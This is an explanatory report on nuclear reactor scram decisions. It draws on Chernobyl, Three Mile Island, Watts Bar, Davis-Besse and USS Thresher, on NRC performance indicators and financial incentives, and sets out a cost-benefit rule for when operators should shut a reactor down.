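| Emergency core cooling | Shut it off at 2 pm on April 25 | Disputed, because the chief engineer had approved it |
| Scram when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 12:43 am | No, the procedures required this at low power |
| Scram on low water in the steam drums | Left it at the lower of two setpoints | Yes |
| Turbine shutdown on low steam pressure | Lowered the setpoint | No |
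| Scram on high or fast-rising power | Left it in service | No |

The crew shut off the emergency cooling system to keep its water out of the circuit during the test. Steinberg's commission counted this as a violation, while the IAEA's advisers accepted the chief engineer's approval as sufficient. The advisers still thought that running for about 11 hours without a vital safety system showed a casual attitude to protection at the plant. Neither group believed the shutoff affected the accident, and the system never received a signal to start.

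At Chernobyl, the crew blocked the automatic scram that would have followed when they disconnected the last turbine, so that they could measure the turbine's vibration with the reactor still running. In 1986, the IAEA's advisers wrote that this scram would have saved the reactor when the test began. By 1992 they had learned that a scram could briefly raise the reactor's power, and they thought this one might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner.

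The most serious breach was a failure to shut down the reactor, not a bypass. The operating procedures required an immediate shutdown if the operating reactivity margin fell to 15 rods. This margin is roughly the number of control rods still in the core, counting a partly inserted rod as a fraction. Just before the test it was about 8, according to a calculation made after the accident. It had also been below 15 for several hours the previous morning.

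The crew therefore had a duty to shut down, based on a fixed limit for the margin, but they had no gauge that showed the margin. A computer some 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and became unreliable that night. The protection system did not monitor the margin either. The staff believed the limit was there to help them keep power even across the core, and nobody had told them that the scram depended on it.

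### What the scram button did

At 1:23:04 am the crew began the test by cutting off the steam to the turbine. For the next 36 seconds the automatic controls held the reactor's power steady. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed AZ-5, the scram button.

Steinberg's commission could not establish why the operator pressed the shutdown button. Dyatlov wrote that the control room was calm and that the staff wanted to shut the reactor down because their work was finished. Steinberg later told Nuclear Engineering International that the shift supervisor ordered the shutdown because the test was complete. If so, the operator was using the button for an ordinary shutdown and did not think there was an emergency.

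Most of the control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, its absorbing part entered the top of the core and slowed the reaction there, while the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom sped up.

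This would have mattered much less if only a few rods had been fully withdrawn, but that night almost all of them started from the top together. Xenon in the middle of the core had also left the upper and lower halves running almost as two separate reactors, so the absorbers entering the top did little to slow the reaction in the lower half. The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully, compared with a limit of about two seconds at Westinghouse plants.

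The rising power then boiled more water. Extra steam lowered the power at Grand Gulf, but in an RBMK the graphite slows the neutrons and the water mostly absorbs them, so extra steam raised the power, which made still more steam.

The alarms for high and fast-rising power came three seconds after the operator pressed the button. The commission cited calculations that power increased by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. Fuel broke apart and burst some of the tubes. The space around the core could withstand about two tubes bursting at once, but more than that burst. The pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and jammed the rods about halfway down. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that two workers died that night and radiation sickness killed another 28 people within weeks.

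The IAEA's advisers were not certain what had started the surge. They thought that the slowing pumps had contributed and that the scram was "probably a decisive contributory factor". Estimates of the surge from the computer models available to them ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power. Steinberg's commission concluded that the scram had started the surge. Its case seems stronger, because the recordings show no rise in power before the operator pressed the button. In 1986, Soviet physicists had also checked 13 possible explanations against the recorded data, and only the effect of the rods matched.

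The commission also thought that from about 12:30 am, scramming the reactor would have damaged the core, though it wanted more studies to confirm this. If it was right, then for almost an hour the crew would have made things worse by pressing the scram button.

### How the blame moved

In August 1986, Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause of the Chernobyl accident was an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and largely repeated it, but six years later they withdrew several of the accusations. No rule had banned running the reactor below 700 megawatts or running all eight main pumps at once, although the flow through some of the pumps was above the limit.

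The designers had known about the rods. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect in 1983. The chief design organisation told the other RBMK plants that it would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but it never imposed the limit. Steinberg said that the institutes behind the design refused to give his commission the accident data, so it had to use the evidence from the criminal case.

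The advisers still considered some of the crew's actions "most ill judged", and thought that withdrawing so many rods would have compromised the scram even if the rods had been properly designed. Operators should know that they need some rods partly inserted in case they have to stop a reactor quickly.

But the commission described how a crew following the procedures could have reached much the same state. If a fault had made the automatic system cut the power sharply, xenon could have used up the margin in about an hour, and a shutdown then could have ended the same way. It is therefore hard to treat the violations as the main cause. A duty to scram is of little use, and may be dangerous, if the people who know the scram is defective have not told the operators.

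Soviet engineers later fitted RBMKs with redesigned rods, a faster scram system and a control-room display of the margin. They also required two keys to bypass the emergency protection, so that one person could not do it alone.

### Three Mile Island: switching off the cooling

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the automatic scram worked. Emergency pumps also started automatically to replace the water escaping through a relief valve that had stuck open, but the crew reduced their flow.

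The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit to control its pressure. The level was high and rising, so they concluded that the circuit had too much water. But water and steam were leaving through the open valve at the top of the tank, and the core was losing cooling water. They had no instrument that showed the water level in the core.

Crews have to be able to stop a safety system that has started by mistake, and this crew believed the pumps were doing harm. The authority to scram could not help, because the reactor had already scrammed. One of the operators, E. R. Frederick, later wrote that he wished he could go back and change two of his decisions. Steinberg's commission quoted him with approval and noted that the Americans had not prosecuted him.

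### Watts Bar: a decision from outside the control room

A rising pressurizer level also caused trouble at Watts Bar on November 11, 2015, with much milder results. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, was warming up Unit 1 after a maintenance outage. Water expands as it warms, so the crew had to keep draining some from the cooling circuit. The normal drain line was closed for a valve repair. The crew were using a backup line and another through the system that removes decay heat, but the startup procedure required them to take the decay heat line out of service before warming the reactor further.

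The operators told the outage control centre, the team that manages the schedule while a plant is shut down, that they doubted the backup line could cope alone. According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 2-2016-042 and Apparent Violations* (2020), a letter setting out preliminary findings, the centre's staff then urged the operators to keep to the schedule, and the shift manager told them to go ahead.

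Over the next 80 minutes, the pressurizer level rose uncontrollably from about 45 percent to 79 percent. Before the high-level alarm sounded, the operators reopened the line through the decay heat system, which brought the level back under control. They skipped a step that required them to start a pump first, and they recorded none of this in the control room log.

No chain reaction was running, so there was nothing to scram. The operators needed to be able to refuse the next startup step, and in theory they could. Under TVA's conduct of operations procedure, quoted in a later NRC evaluation, crews were to "stop when unsure" and not let production override safety.

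In practice, many operators told the NRC, senior managers at the site expected anyone who wanted to stop or delay a scheduled operation to show that it was unsafe or that the procedures prohibited it, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020). This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to stop, the reverse of Niagara Mohawk's rule about doubtful instruments.

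The shift manager at Cooper chose to phone a supervisor to ask what a rule meant. The shift manager at Watts Bar gave two accounts of who had influenced him. He told NRC investigators that nobody had raised concerns about the startup and that nobody outside the control room had affected his decision. But in emails and in interviews with others, he said that he had been talked into it, that senior management had really made the decision, and that his crew had not wanted to continue.

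According to the preliminary findings, TVA held both the control room and the outage control centre responsible in a draft of its internal review, but removed the criticism of the centre from the final version. The NRC did not include this removal among the violations it eventually cited.

### What the NRC punished

In March 2016 the NRC warned TVA that its operators feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. The agency took until November 2020 to cite five violations and propose fines of $903,471. It also cited two managers and a plant operator individually, according to an NRC press release.

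One of the five violations was the crew's failure to stop when unsure. According to the NRC, TVA had argued that its rules on conservative decision-making were general principles, and that citing a company for breaking them would be a "sea change". The NRC decided it could enforce them, which means a rule about judgement can be binding even when no reading has passed a setpoint. But it did not fine TVA for that violation, and it described the breach mostly in terms of the control room's mistakes.

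TVA contested most of the findings. The NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) upheld all five violations but no longer classed three of them as wilful, and it cut the total penalty to $303,471. All of that was for the shift manager's misleading account to investigators, which TVA did not dispute, and none was for the startup itself.

This outcome is defensible, because the event did no damage and the NRC cannot regulate a plant whose staff it cannot believe. But the fine does little to discourage managers from pressuring a crew. The NRC blamed the site vice president and the plant manager for the weak decision-making at Watts Bar, yet the only conduct it fined was a shift manager's failure to tell investigators the truth.

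### Davis-Besse: a hazard the crew could not see

The operators at Watts Bar could see the water rising, but at Davis-Besse the danger was hidden in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The argument about shutting down Davis-Besse was between the company and the NRC.

In spring 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found that coolant had leaked from some of the metal tubes that carry the control rod drives through the reactor lid. Lochbaum (2016) reports in *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…* that the NRC then decided that 12 of the country's 69 pressurized water reactors had leaked in this way or were highly likely to. In August it told their owners to inspect the tubes by the end of the year.

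Inspecting Davis-Besse meant shutting the reactor down, and its owner wanted to wait for the next refuelling, due in April 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by December 31 and told the Commission that they meant to issue it. They then dropped the order, and the agency and the company settled on a mid-February shutdown.

The staff explained their change of mind to the NRC's executive director using five safety principles that the agency applies to decisions about risk. Three of the principles were clearly not met, and a fourth probably was not. The staff could not judge the fifth because that required the inspection, which they had just agreed to postpone.

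The reactor shut down on February 16, 2002. Workers found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a deep cavity into the lid, leaving little more than a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC concluded that the reactor had come closer to a meltdown than any other since Three Mile Island. It fined the owner a record $5.45 million and required 29 safety fixes before a restart, which took 25 months.

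Lochbaum is a long-standing critic of the NRC, and his account reflects that. In the staff's defence, they were worried about cracked tubes and did not know about the cavity. The acid had also been causing corrosion for years, so postponing the inspection by seven weeks added little to the total risk. But the staff had strong circumstantial evidence of a problem, and they let the reactor keep running without the one check that could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

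### How far the operator's authority reaches

Suppose a reactor operator at Davis-Besse had read about Oconee and scrammed the reactor in December 2001. An operator who sincerely believed the reactor was in jeopardy would have had the authority to do so, but operators cannot keep a reactor shut down until someone inspects the lid. Every safety system would probably have worked properly, and the cause of the scram would have been obvious, so under restart rules like those at Nine Mile Point or Vogtle, the plant could have been running again within days with the cavity still in the lid.

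The authority to scram suits events that a crew can see developing over seconds or hours. Slower hazards show up in inspection records, engineering studies and reports from other plants, which shift crews mostly don't read but managers, designers and regulators do. The flaw in Chernobyl's control rods was this kind of hazard until the night of the test. Engineers had known about it for three years, but nobody had told the operator who pressed the scram button.

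Someone else therefore needs the authority and the duty to stop a reactor for a slow hazard. The NRC has the authority and has sometimes used it. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in the computer code used in their earthquake analysis, although the official in charge thought a serious accident was unlikely. In 1987 it shut down both working reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, calling their continued operation an immediate threat to the public.

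The duty is much less clear. Congress's auditors examined the Davis-Besse affair and reported in 2004 that the NRC had detailed checklists for allowing a shut-down reactor to restart, but no criteria for deciding when a running reactor was unsafe enough to shut down. Lochbaum suggests that the NRC ask whether a running reactor would be safe to start if it were already shut down. Davis-Besse would almost certainly have failed that test in December 2001.

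## What makes operators reluctant to scram, and what counters it?

Operators who see a hazard developing may still want to wait. A scram loses the company about two days of sales, adds to a count that the NRC keeps for each plant, and can embarrass the person who ordered it if nothing was wrong. People in the industry have worried about these pressures since at least 1985. Showing that the pressures exist is much easier than showing that they delayed a particular scram, because crews rarely write down that they were thinking about the scram count.

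### The argument over counting scrams

In the early 1980s the average American reactor scrammed automatically five or six times a year, and the industry wanted fewer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to raise standards at its plants, asked companies to set targets for 1990 for automatic scrams and several other performance measures.

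INPO did not want the NRC to apply the same pressure. In July 1985 its president, Zack Pate, told the agency that operators must never worry about starting a scram they believed was necessary. He repeated the warning for years, most fully in a letter of September 1989. Taylor, the NRC's acting executive director, sent that letter and a proposed reply to the commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989).

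INPO had reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams. Pate also wrote that since early 1988 operators at several plants had been slow to scram by hand when conditions called for it. He admitted that he could not directly attribute the delays to the NRC, but said it had emphasised scram trends at most of those plants. This is weak evidence because about 60 percent of the assessments mentioned scrams, so most plants in any group would probably have had such a mention.

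Pate's best evidence came from maintenance, where one of the NRC's regional offices had pressed a plant to reduce its backlog of repair orders. Plant staff became reluctant to report defects, and a visiting INPO team found that an exceptionally large share of the defects it noticed were missing from the repair system. So staff do sometimes respond to pressure to lower a count by leaving out things that belong in it. Operators can't hide a scram, but they can respond to similar pressure by delaying one.

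The NRC's staff generally disagreed with Pate. They thought his examples did not show widespread misuse of the figures, though they planned to clarify their guidance. Pate's position was a little awkward, since INPO's targets put pressure on plants too. INPO tried to limit this pressure by discussing the figures mainly with senior executives and by not publishing data on manual scrams.

### The indicator that survived

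In April 2000 the NRC began a new oversight system that included an indicator called "unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours". A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, and 7,000 hours is about a year of running at 80 percent availability. The company divides the number of unplanned scrams in the past four quarters by the hours the reactor was critical, then multiplies by 7,000. A reactor that scrammed twice in 8,000 hours scores 1.75. A score above about 3 takes the plant out of the best category and brings extra inspection. Manual scrams count the same as automatic ones.

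Some industry representatives objected that this sent managers and operators the wrong message. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), a notice to reactor owners, describes their proposed replacement. Companies would count "unplanned reactor shutdowns", defined as those completed within 15 minutes of the first step to slow the reaction.

This seems unlikely to have helped, because a manual scram takes seconds and would still have counted. A shutdown that took 16 minutes would not have counted, which could have made a slow shutdown more attractive than a scram.

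Volunteer plants, including Salem, FitzPatrick and Vogtle, tested the replacement indicator for six months from October 2000 and reported the same eight scrams under both definitions. The NRC's staff then checked the 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000 and found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have caught six of them, but the joint NRC and industry working group could not find one for the other seven. The NRC (2002) concluded that the new indicator would not resolve the worry about hesitation and might make it worse, so it kept the old one.

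The NRC was right to reject the replacement definition, but the pilot did not show that the original was harmless. The pilot only compared the two definitions, and none of the NRC's five criteria involved measuring how quickly crews scrammed. A simpler option was to leave manual scrams out of the count, as INPO did in its published figures. That would have given crews a reason to scram before the automatic system did. But a plant in constant trouble could then have looked healthy if its operators scrammed first.

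The indicator is still in use. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2025) covers it, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) confirms in a 2026 paper, available from the NRC, that it counts both kinds of scram. NEI now cites this as a reason that a second indicator, for scrams with complications, adds little.

Entergy and the NRC's inspectors also disagreed about how to count Grand Gulf's power swings in 2016. Entergy wanted to report the whole event as one unplanned scram. The inspectors thought it should also count under a separate indicator for unplanned power changes of more than 20 percent, because the operators' own troubleshooting had caused the largest swings. Under Entergy's reading, a crew that scrammed in the first minute would get the same score as one that waited 44 minutes, whereas the inspectors' reading would penalize the delay.

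### Pressure from money

Quinn and colleagues put the downtime after a reactor trip at about two days. An average American reactor would lose about 46,000 megawatt-hours of output in that time, worth roughly $1.8 million at a wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

How much this matters to the owner depends on how the owner earns its money. Until the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices owned all the country's power reactors, and their returns depended very little on how efficiently the reactors ran. But Pate's 1989 letter mentions several state regulators that were considering, or had already started, tying a utility's rate of return to particular performance figures. He thought such schemes would ultimately harm safety.

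John Ahearne, a former NRC commissioner whom Pate quoted, thought performance incentives were a sound idea in general, but he would not have wanted to fly with airlines whose regulators rewarded them for how many hours their aircraft operated.

A bonus tied to output, or to a low scram count, would put the same pressure on individuals. Such a bonus would probably matter more to a shift manager than a small change in the company's rate of return.

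Deregulation gave owners a much stronger interest in output. Companies sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which sold their power in competitive markets and lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers expected these owners to neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this using difference-in-differences, comparing the change in several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. This removes any improvement that all the reactors shared, such as the effect of a new NRC rule.

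Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she said only that safety had not worsened and may have improved. She attributes this to competitive markets, which give managers good reason to avoid safety incidents.

Davis-Besse's 25-month shutdown was about 380 times as long as the shutdown after an ordinary scram. An owner who cared only about electricity sales should therefore accept a scram whenever it had more than about a 1 in 380 chance of preventing a shutdown that long.

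This is the best evidence here on financial incentives, and it goes against the simple view that a company with more to lose from a scram will run its reactors less safely. But recorded safety measures usually miss a scram that a crew should have ordered and didn't, unless something else went wrong. The result is also an average across many plants, and a plant close to closing may behave differently. Hausman (2014) noted that American reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable.

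### Why there are fewer scrams

American reactors scram much less often than they used to.

| Period | Scrams per reactor per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1982 | 5.5 | Automatic scrams only |
| 1986–1990 | 2.8 for pressurized water reactors, 2.5 for boiling water reactors | Reactor trips |
| 2000 | About 0.9 | All 92 reported scrams |
| 2007 to mid-2012 | About 0.7 | All 383 scrams |

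The first figure comes from INPO's letters and the second from NRC's *Issue 144*, a study of turbines that fail to stop after a scram. The last two are national totals divided by about 103 reactors. Grand Gulf's three manual scrams in just over seven months of 2024 and 2025 would have been ordinary in the early 1980s.

The industry's explanation is that the plants got better. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the companies' safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and the NRC's greater focus on risk. The trade association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but engineering offers many ways to avoid scrams that don't depend on operators hesitating. Quinn and colleagues examined 96 scrams closely and found that feedwater control systems caused about a quarter of them, mostly through electronic faults. They thought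 a backup controller for each valve could prevent most of these.

The other possibility, that crews now tolerate conditions that would once have made them scram, can't explain most of the fall in the scram rate. The rate dropped by about three quarters between the late 1980s and 2012, so crews would have had to hold off in three of every four events that used to end in a scram. Many of those events would then have reached a setpoint and triggered an automatic scram anyway. Automatic scrams per reactor also fell, by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988 according to INPO, and a crew doesn't prevent an automatic scram by waiting.

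A smaller amount of hesitation could easily go unnoticed in these figures. With about 70 scrams a year, the national total varies by about eight in either direction by chance alone, so nobody would notice from the total if crews wrongly avoided three or four. A delay often doesn't change the total. At Grand Gulf in 2016, the reactor scrammed once, and it would still have scrammed once if the crew had acted in the first minute.

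Other data would be more useful:

- **Manual and automatic scrams, counted separately.** If crews are waiting longer, equipment should end a growing share of the events that operators could have ended themselves. If the plants are simply better, both kinds should fall. The share for a single period can't show a trend.
- **The delay before each scram.** Plant computers record when a reading crossed a limit and when the rods moved. Investigators used such records at Cooper and Salem, and a company could do the same after every scram.
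- **Upsets that did not end in a scram.** If pump failures and valve faults have become rarer at the same rate as scrams, better equipment is the likely reason. If the faults are as common as ever, someone should look at what the crews did about them.
- **Repeated simulator tests.** A company can give its crews the same fault every few years and time them.

The first of these requires someone to count manual scrams, which INPO wanted the NRC to stop doing. A regulator could still collect the numbers without using them to grade plants.

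### Drawing the line in advance

Written scram criteria are the most direct remedy. A crew with a number to act on doesn't have to weigh two days of electricity sales against a vague worry. A crew can still talk itself out of following a clear instruction, as happened at Cooper in 2003, but without that instruction the inspectors would have had little to object to.

No procedure covers everything, so experienced managers set some limits themselves. Hayes (2012), in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, studied people who made operating decisions at a nuclear power station, a chemical plant and an air navigation service. When something abnormal happened, they drew what she calls a "line in the sand", a limit for that situation beyond which they would not continue.

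These managers judged risk by the state of the safety barriers that still stood between the problem and an accident, rather than calculating it from first principles. For example, a shift manager with one of two backup pumps out of service might shut down the reactor if the second pump showed any sign of trouble, even if the licence allowed several more hours of operation.

The method is attractive because people choose the limit before they have spent an hour trying to save the situation. The crew also has to know the limit. At Grand Gulf in 2016, the operators could not hold their supervisor to a limit they had never heard. Hayes suggests making the practice a formal procedure, which would let others audit the decision. Her study is good evidence that experienced people at three organisations work this way, but it does not show that they shut down sooner than other people would.

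American plants already have some practices that could counter this reluctance. According to the NRC's training manual, a crew's briefing before a complicated job should cover "abort criteria", the conditions under which the crew will stop the job. The manual also describes short briefings during a disturbance, in which the supervisor asks every crew member for input. These give a junior operator who wants to scram a regular chance to say so, though the crew should not wait for a briefing if the reactor is in danger.

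### Who has to prove their case

Conservative decision-making applies where no limit has been set. It calls for putting the plant in a known safe condition, which may mean lowering power, stopping a test or scramming. In practice the rule is mainly about the burden of proof. Staff should ask for proof that a system is safe enough to run, rather than accept a lack of proof that it is too dangerous, according to a list of advice in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

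Companies turn this into short phrases that people can remember under stress. A staff handbook from Ameren, which runs the Callaway plant in Missouri, lists "Stop When Unsure" among its error-prevention tools. TVA had almost the same words in its procedures before the Watts Bar startup, so the slogan isn't enough if the people who set the schedule ignore it.

The rule also depends on someone feeling unsure. The Grand Gulf crew had a correct explanation for the power swings and so felt less doubt than it should have. A fixed limit would have worked better there, because operators have to act on it however confident they are. Conservative decision-making probably helps most when a crew is already uneasy and wants a reason to stop that others will accept.

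### Practice, support and review

Simulator drills make the physical act of scramming routine and let junior operators practise contradicting a supervisor. They reproduce the reasons for reluctance less well, because a simulated scram loses no electricity sales and the crew knows that the instructor has planned a fault. The Grand Gulf crew had done well in the simulator shortly before it responded slowly to the power swings. Drills would test reluctance better if some included an ambiguous fault, a phone call from the grid controller and a manager who wanted to keep the reactor running.

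Managers can also tell crews that they will support any scram made in good faith. This is easy and worth doing, but operators will give more weight to what happened to the last person who scrammed unnecessarily. The advice in Nuclear Engineering International includes discussing the unofficial messages that staff receive from the company. This is sensible, because a manager who praises a record run without a scram implies that scrams are unwelcome.

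Peer review has somewhat better evidence behind it. INPO sends teams of experienced people to watch how a plant works, and one of these teams found the unreported defects behind the improving maintenance figures. A similar team could ask operators privately whether they would feel free to scram, and compare their answers with the plant's logs. The weakness of peer review is that people behave better when visitors are watching.

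Both the IAEA and Georgia Power tried to reduce operators' fear of being blamed for a needless scram. Reviews that don't punish operators for one address that fear most directly. The case for such reviews is mostly common sense, since people are more willing to do something if it won't get them into trouble.

Even a kind review can be a burden. Every scram brings forms, interviews and a wait for permission to restart, while a crew that considers a scram and decides against it usually has no paperwork. A company could reduce this imbalance by briefly reviewing each case where someone recommended a scram and the crew kept the reactor running. These reviews would also show the company how often its crews hesitate.

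## Is scramming always the safe choice?

Scramming is usually the safe choice, but it can occasionally cause an accident, as it probably did at Chernobyl. A crew deciding whether to scram has to weigh that risk and the cost of the outage against the risk of keeping the reactor running.

### A decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that running on leads to a severe accident, and *r* the chance that the scram itself leads to one. *L* is the loss from such an accident and *C* is the cost of the outage, both in dollars. On average, running on costs *p* × *L* and scramming costs *C* + *r* × *L*, so the crew should scram when

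*p* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *L*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives a threshold for *p*, which is *C*/*L* + *r*.

The threshold for scramming can be low. Suppose a scram keeps a 1,000-megawatt reactor off for 48 hours. The plant loses 48,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $1.92 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. Suppose also that a severe accident would cost $100 billion and that one scram in a million would lead to one. The crew should then scram if continuing to run carries more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a severe accident.

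This probability is far below the 1 in 380 at which an owner that cared only about electricity sales would scram. Other people would bear much of the $100 billion cost, which is a good reason not to let owners set the threshold based on their own losses.

The threshold rises with *r*:

| Chance that the scram causes an accident (*r*) | Scram if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
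| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 102 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,002 in 100,000 |

In the top row, nearly all of the threshold comes from the lost electricity. In the bottom row, the electricity hardly matters, and the crew is comparing two risks. When the shift manager at Cooper wrote in his log that a scram would put the plant through another disturbance, he was in effect arguing that *r* was too large to ignore.

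### How risky is an ordinary scram?

Estimates of *r* have to come from models of what could go wrong, because nobody can measure it by counting accidents. American reactors scram about 70 times a year, so a risk of one in a million per scram would produce one accident in roughly 14,000 years.

The NRC runs a programme to identify events that could have led to core damage. Since 1988 it has screened out scrams in which no safety equipment failed, because most of them carry relatively little risk. The cutoff is a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, or higher at some plants, so a scram that was screened out may still have carried a risk above one in a million.

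The NRC has also estimated the risk from a turbine that keeps drawing steam after the reactor scrams. This happened at Crystal River in Florida, where the operators could not stop the turbine by hand either. They disconnected the generator, which made the turbine speed up until its overspeed protection stopped it, 14 seconds after the scram. A turbine that keeps running can cool the reactor vessel too abruptly, burst tubes in a steam generator, or spin fast enough to throw off pieces of metal.

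The NRC estimated that the turbine fails to stop after about one scram in 600. Most plants can still cut off the steam with isolation valves. Dividing the NRC's yearly figures by the number of scrams gives a risk of about 5 core melts per billion scrams for pressurized water reactors with these valves. For the three reactors at Oconee, which didn't have them, the risk was about 200 per billion.

Other failures add to *r*, such as losing the feedwater pumps, as happened after a scram at Grand Gulf in 2024. One in a million still seems a reasonable working figure for a healthy plant. The threshold in the example would double only if the true value were about 20 times as high.

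### Shutting down with broken safety equipment

On February 12, 1982, Unit 1 at the McGuire plant in North Carolina lost the pumps that inject cooling water at high pressure. Its technical specifications required a fairly rapid shutdown. But a shutdown can disturb the plant, and some shutdowns use the equipment that has failed. One of the NRC's regional offices asked whether the rule might make a plant less safe.

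The NRC's *Issue 59* mainly analyzes required shutdowns, which are often gradual, but the trade-off is the same as for a scram. It considers a boiling water reactor that has lost both backup systems that supply water if the main feedwater fails. It compares the risk that shutting down would cause a loss of feedwater with the risk that the feedwater would fail anyway if the plant kept running.

| Choice | Estimated core damage per million reactor-years |
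|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 3.5 |
| Run for 1 more day | 2.2 |
| Run for 1.5 more days | 3.2 |
| Run for 2 more days | 4.3 |

On these figures, the plant should keep running if staff can repair the equipment within about a day and a half, and shut down otherwise.

The result is fragile, as the NRC acknowledged. The analysts' data showed 0.07 feedwater disturbances a year during startups and shutdowns, and they assumed 12 shutdowns a year. That gives just under 0.006 per shutdown, which they rounded up to 0.01. The case for staying at power for even one day depends on that rounding. Without it, the figure for shutting down at once would be about 2.0, slightly better than the figure for running another day.

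The NRC saw a clearer case for leaving a reactor in hot shutdown when the licence would require cold shutdown. But it did not write a general rule, because there were too many combinations of failures and many of the decisions would be finely balanced. By then it had adopted the emergency rule that lets a company depart from its licence, and it thought this largely dealt with the safety problem. It also suggested that owners look for such situations in advance and ask to amend their licences, to avoid "crisis-type decisions".

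Even a licence amendment might not have solved McGuire's problem. If it allowed three days for repairs and they took four, the crew would still have to shut down without the pumps.

### When the grid is weak

When a large reactor scrams, the grid loses about 1,000 megawatts almost at once. If the grid is already short of supply, this loss could contribute to a blackout. After the scram, the plant needs power from the same grid to run its normal cooling pumps, with diesel generators as a backup.

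Suppose, again only for illustration, that a scram has a 1 in 100 chance of cutting off the plant's outside power, and that one such loss in 10,000 leads to core damage. The scram then adds one in a million to *r* and barely raises the threshold. If the grid is so weak that the scram has an even chance of cutting off the power, the threshold rises to about 7 in 100,000.

A blackout would also harm other people, which adds to *C*. A 1 in 100 chance of a blackout costing $1 billion adds $10 million, five times the value of the lost electricity, and brings the threshold in the original example to about 12 in 100,000. The crew then has a good reason to warn the grid controller or lower the power gradually if the problem allows it. But 12 in 100,000 is still small, and the risk is probably higher than that when a crew seriously doubts the reactor is under control.

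### USS Thresher

On a submarine, a scram can take away the power needed to reach the surface. The American nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive off New England on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. At about 9:11 am, when it was near its maximum permitted depth of 1,300 feet, its reactor coolant pumps apparently stopped or slowed. Two minutes later the crew told an escort ship that they had "minor difficulties" and were trying to blow the water out of the ballast tanks. The hull collapsed at about 9:18.

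The U.S. Navy's court of inquiry concluded that seawater had probably leaked into the engine room and that an electrical fault had then scrammed the reactor. The crew's procedure after a scram was to shut off steam to the engine room, which stopped the main engines and the generators that supplied most of the electricity. A battery-powered motor could drive the submarine at only about five knots. The ballast system probably failed too. When investigators tested a sister ship's system, ice blocked the air valves within about 30 seconds.

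The Thresher's crew had about seven minutes to restart the reactor. Following the standard procedure took seven to ten minutes, according to *Unraveling the Thresher's Story*, an account by a retired navy captain (Yurso, 2017).

The Thresher's crew may not have needed to restart the reactor. Decay heat and the heat stored in the metal and water could have kept making steam for a while. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, testified that this would have been enough to drive the submarine to the surface. His staff had a procedure for using the steam but had authorised it on only one submarine, the George Washington, according to a volunteer research team writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. Yurso reports later tests in which a reactor like the Thresher's could supply steam for more than 20 minutes after a scram without damage. If so, shutting off the steam was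 not necessary to protect the reactor, and it deprived the crew of power they needed.

The reactor may not have scrammed. Yurso says underwater recordings prove it did, but according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Energy, specialists who re-examined the acoustic evidence could not tell whether the reactor had even slowed, and a crew probably would not have described a leak serious enough to stop the reactor as a minor difficulty. Either way, a scram at that depth would have been very dangerous.

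The simple rule needs a change for submarines, where continuing to run the reactor might damage it, but scramming might lose the ship and everyone aboard. The captain has to multiply the probability of each loss by its severity, and might reasonably accept a high chance of ruining the reactor to get to the surface.

After the accident, the navy made scrams rarer and less dangerous. Rickover cut the number of conditions that could shut a reactor down and shortened the restart, continuing work he had already begun. The court recommended running the coolant pumps at low speed on deep dives, when they could keep running on the battery. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that at high speed the pumps depended on the steam-driven generators, so if the generators stopped, the pumps stopped and the reactor scrammed. The navy also approved the procedure for using leftover steam on all its nuclear submarines.

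### Why the rules still favour a scram

A power reactor does not have to climb to the surface, and its *r* is normally tiny. The crew usually knows much less about *p*. Suppose an operator is 99 percent sure that a strange reading is harmless, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that would cause an accident one time in 100. The overall chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, five times the threshold in the first example, so the operator would be right to scram despite being nearly certain that nothing is wrong.

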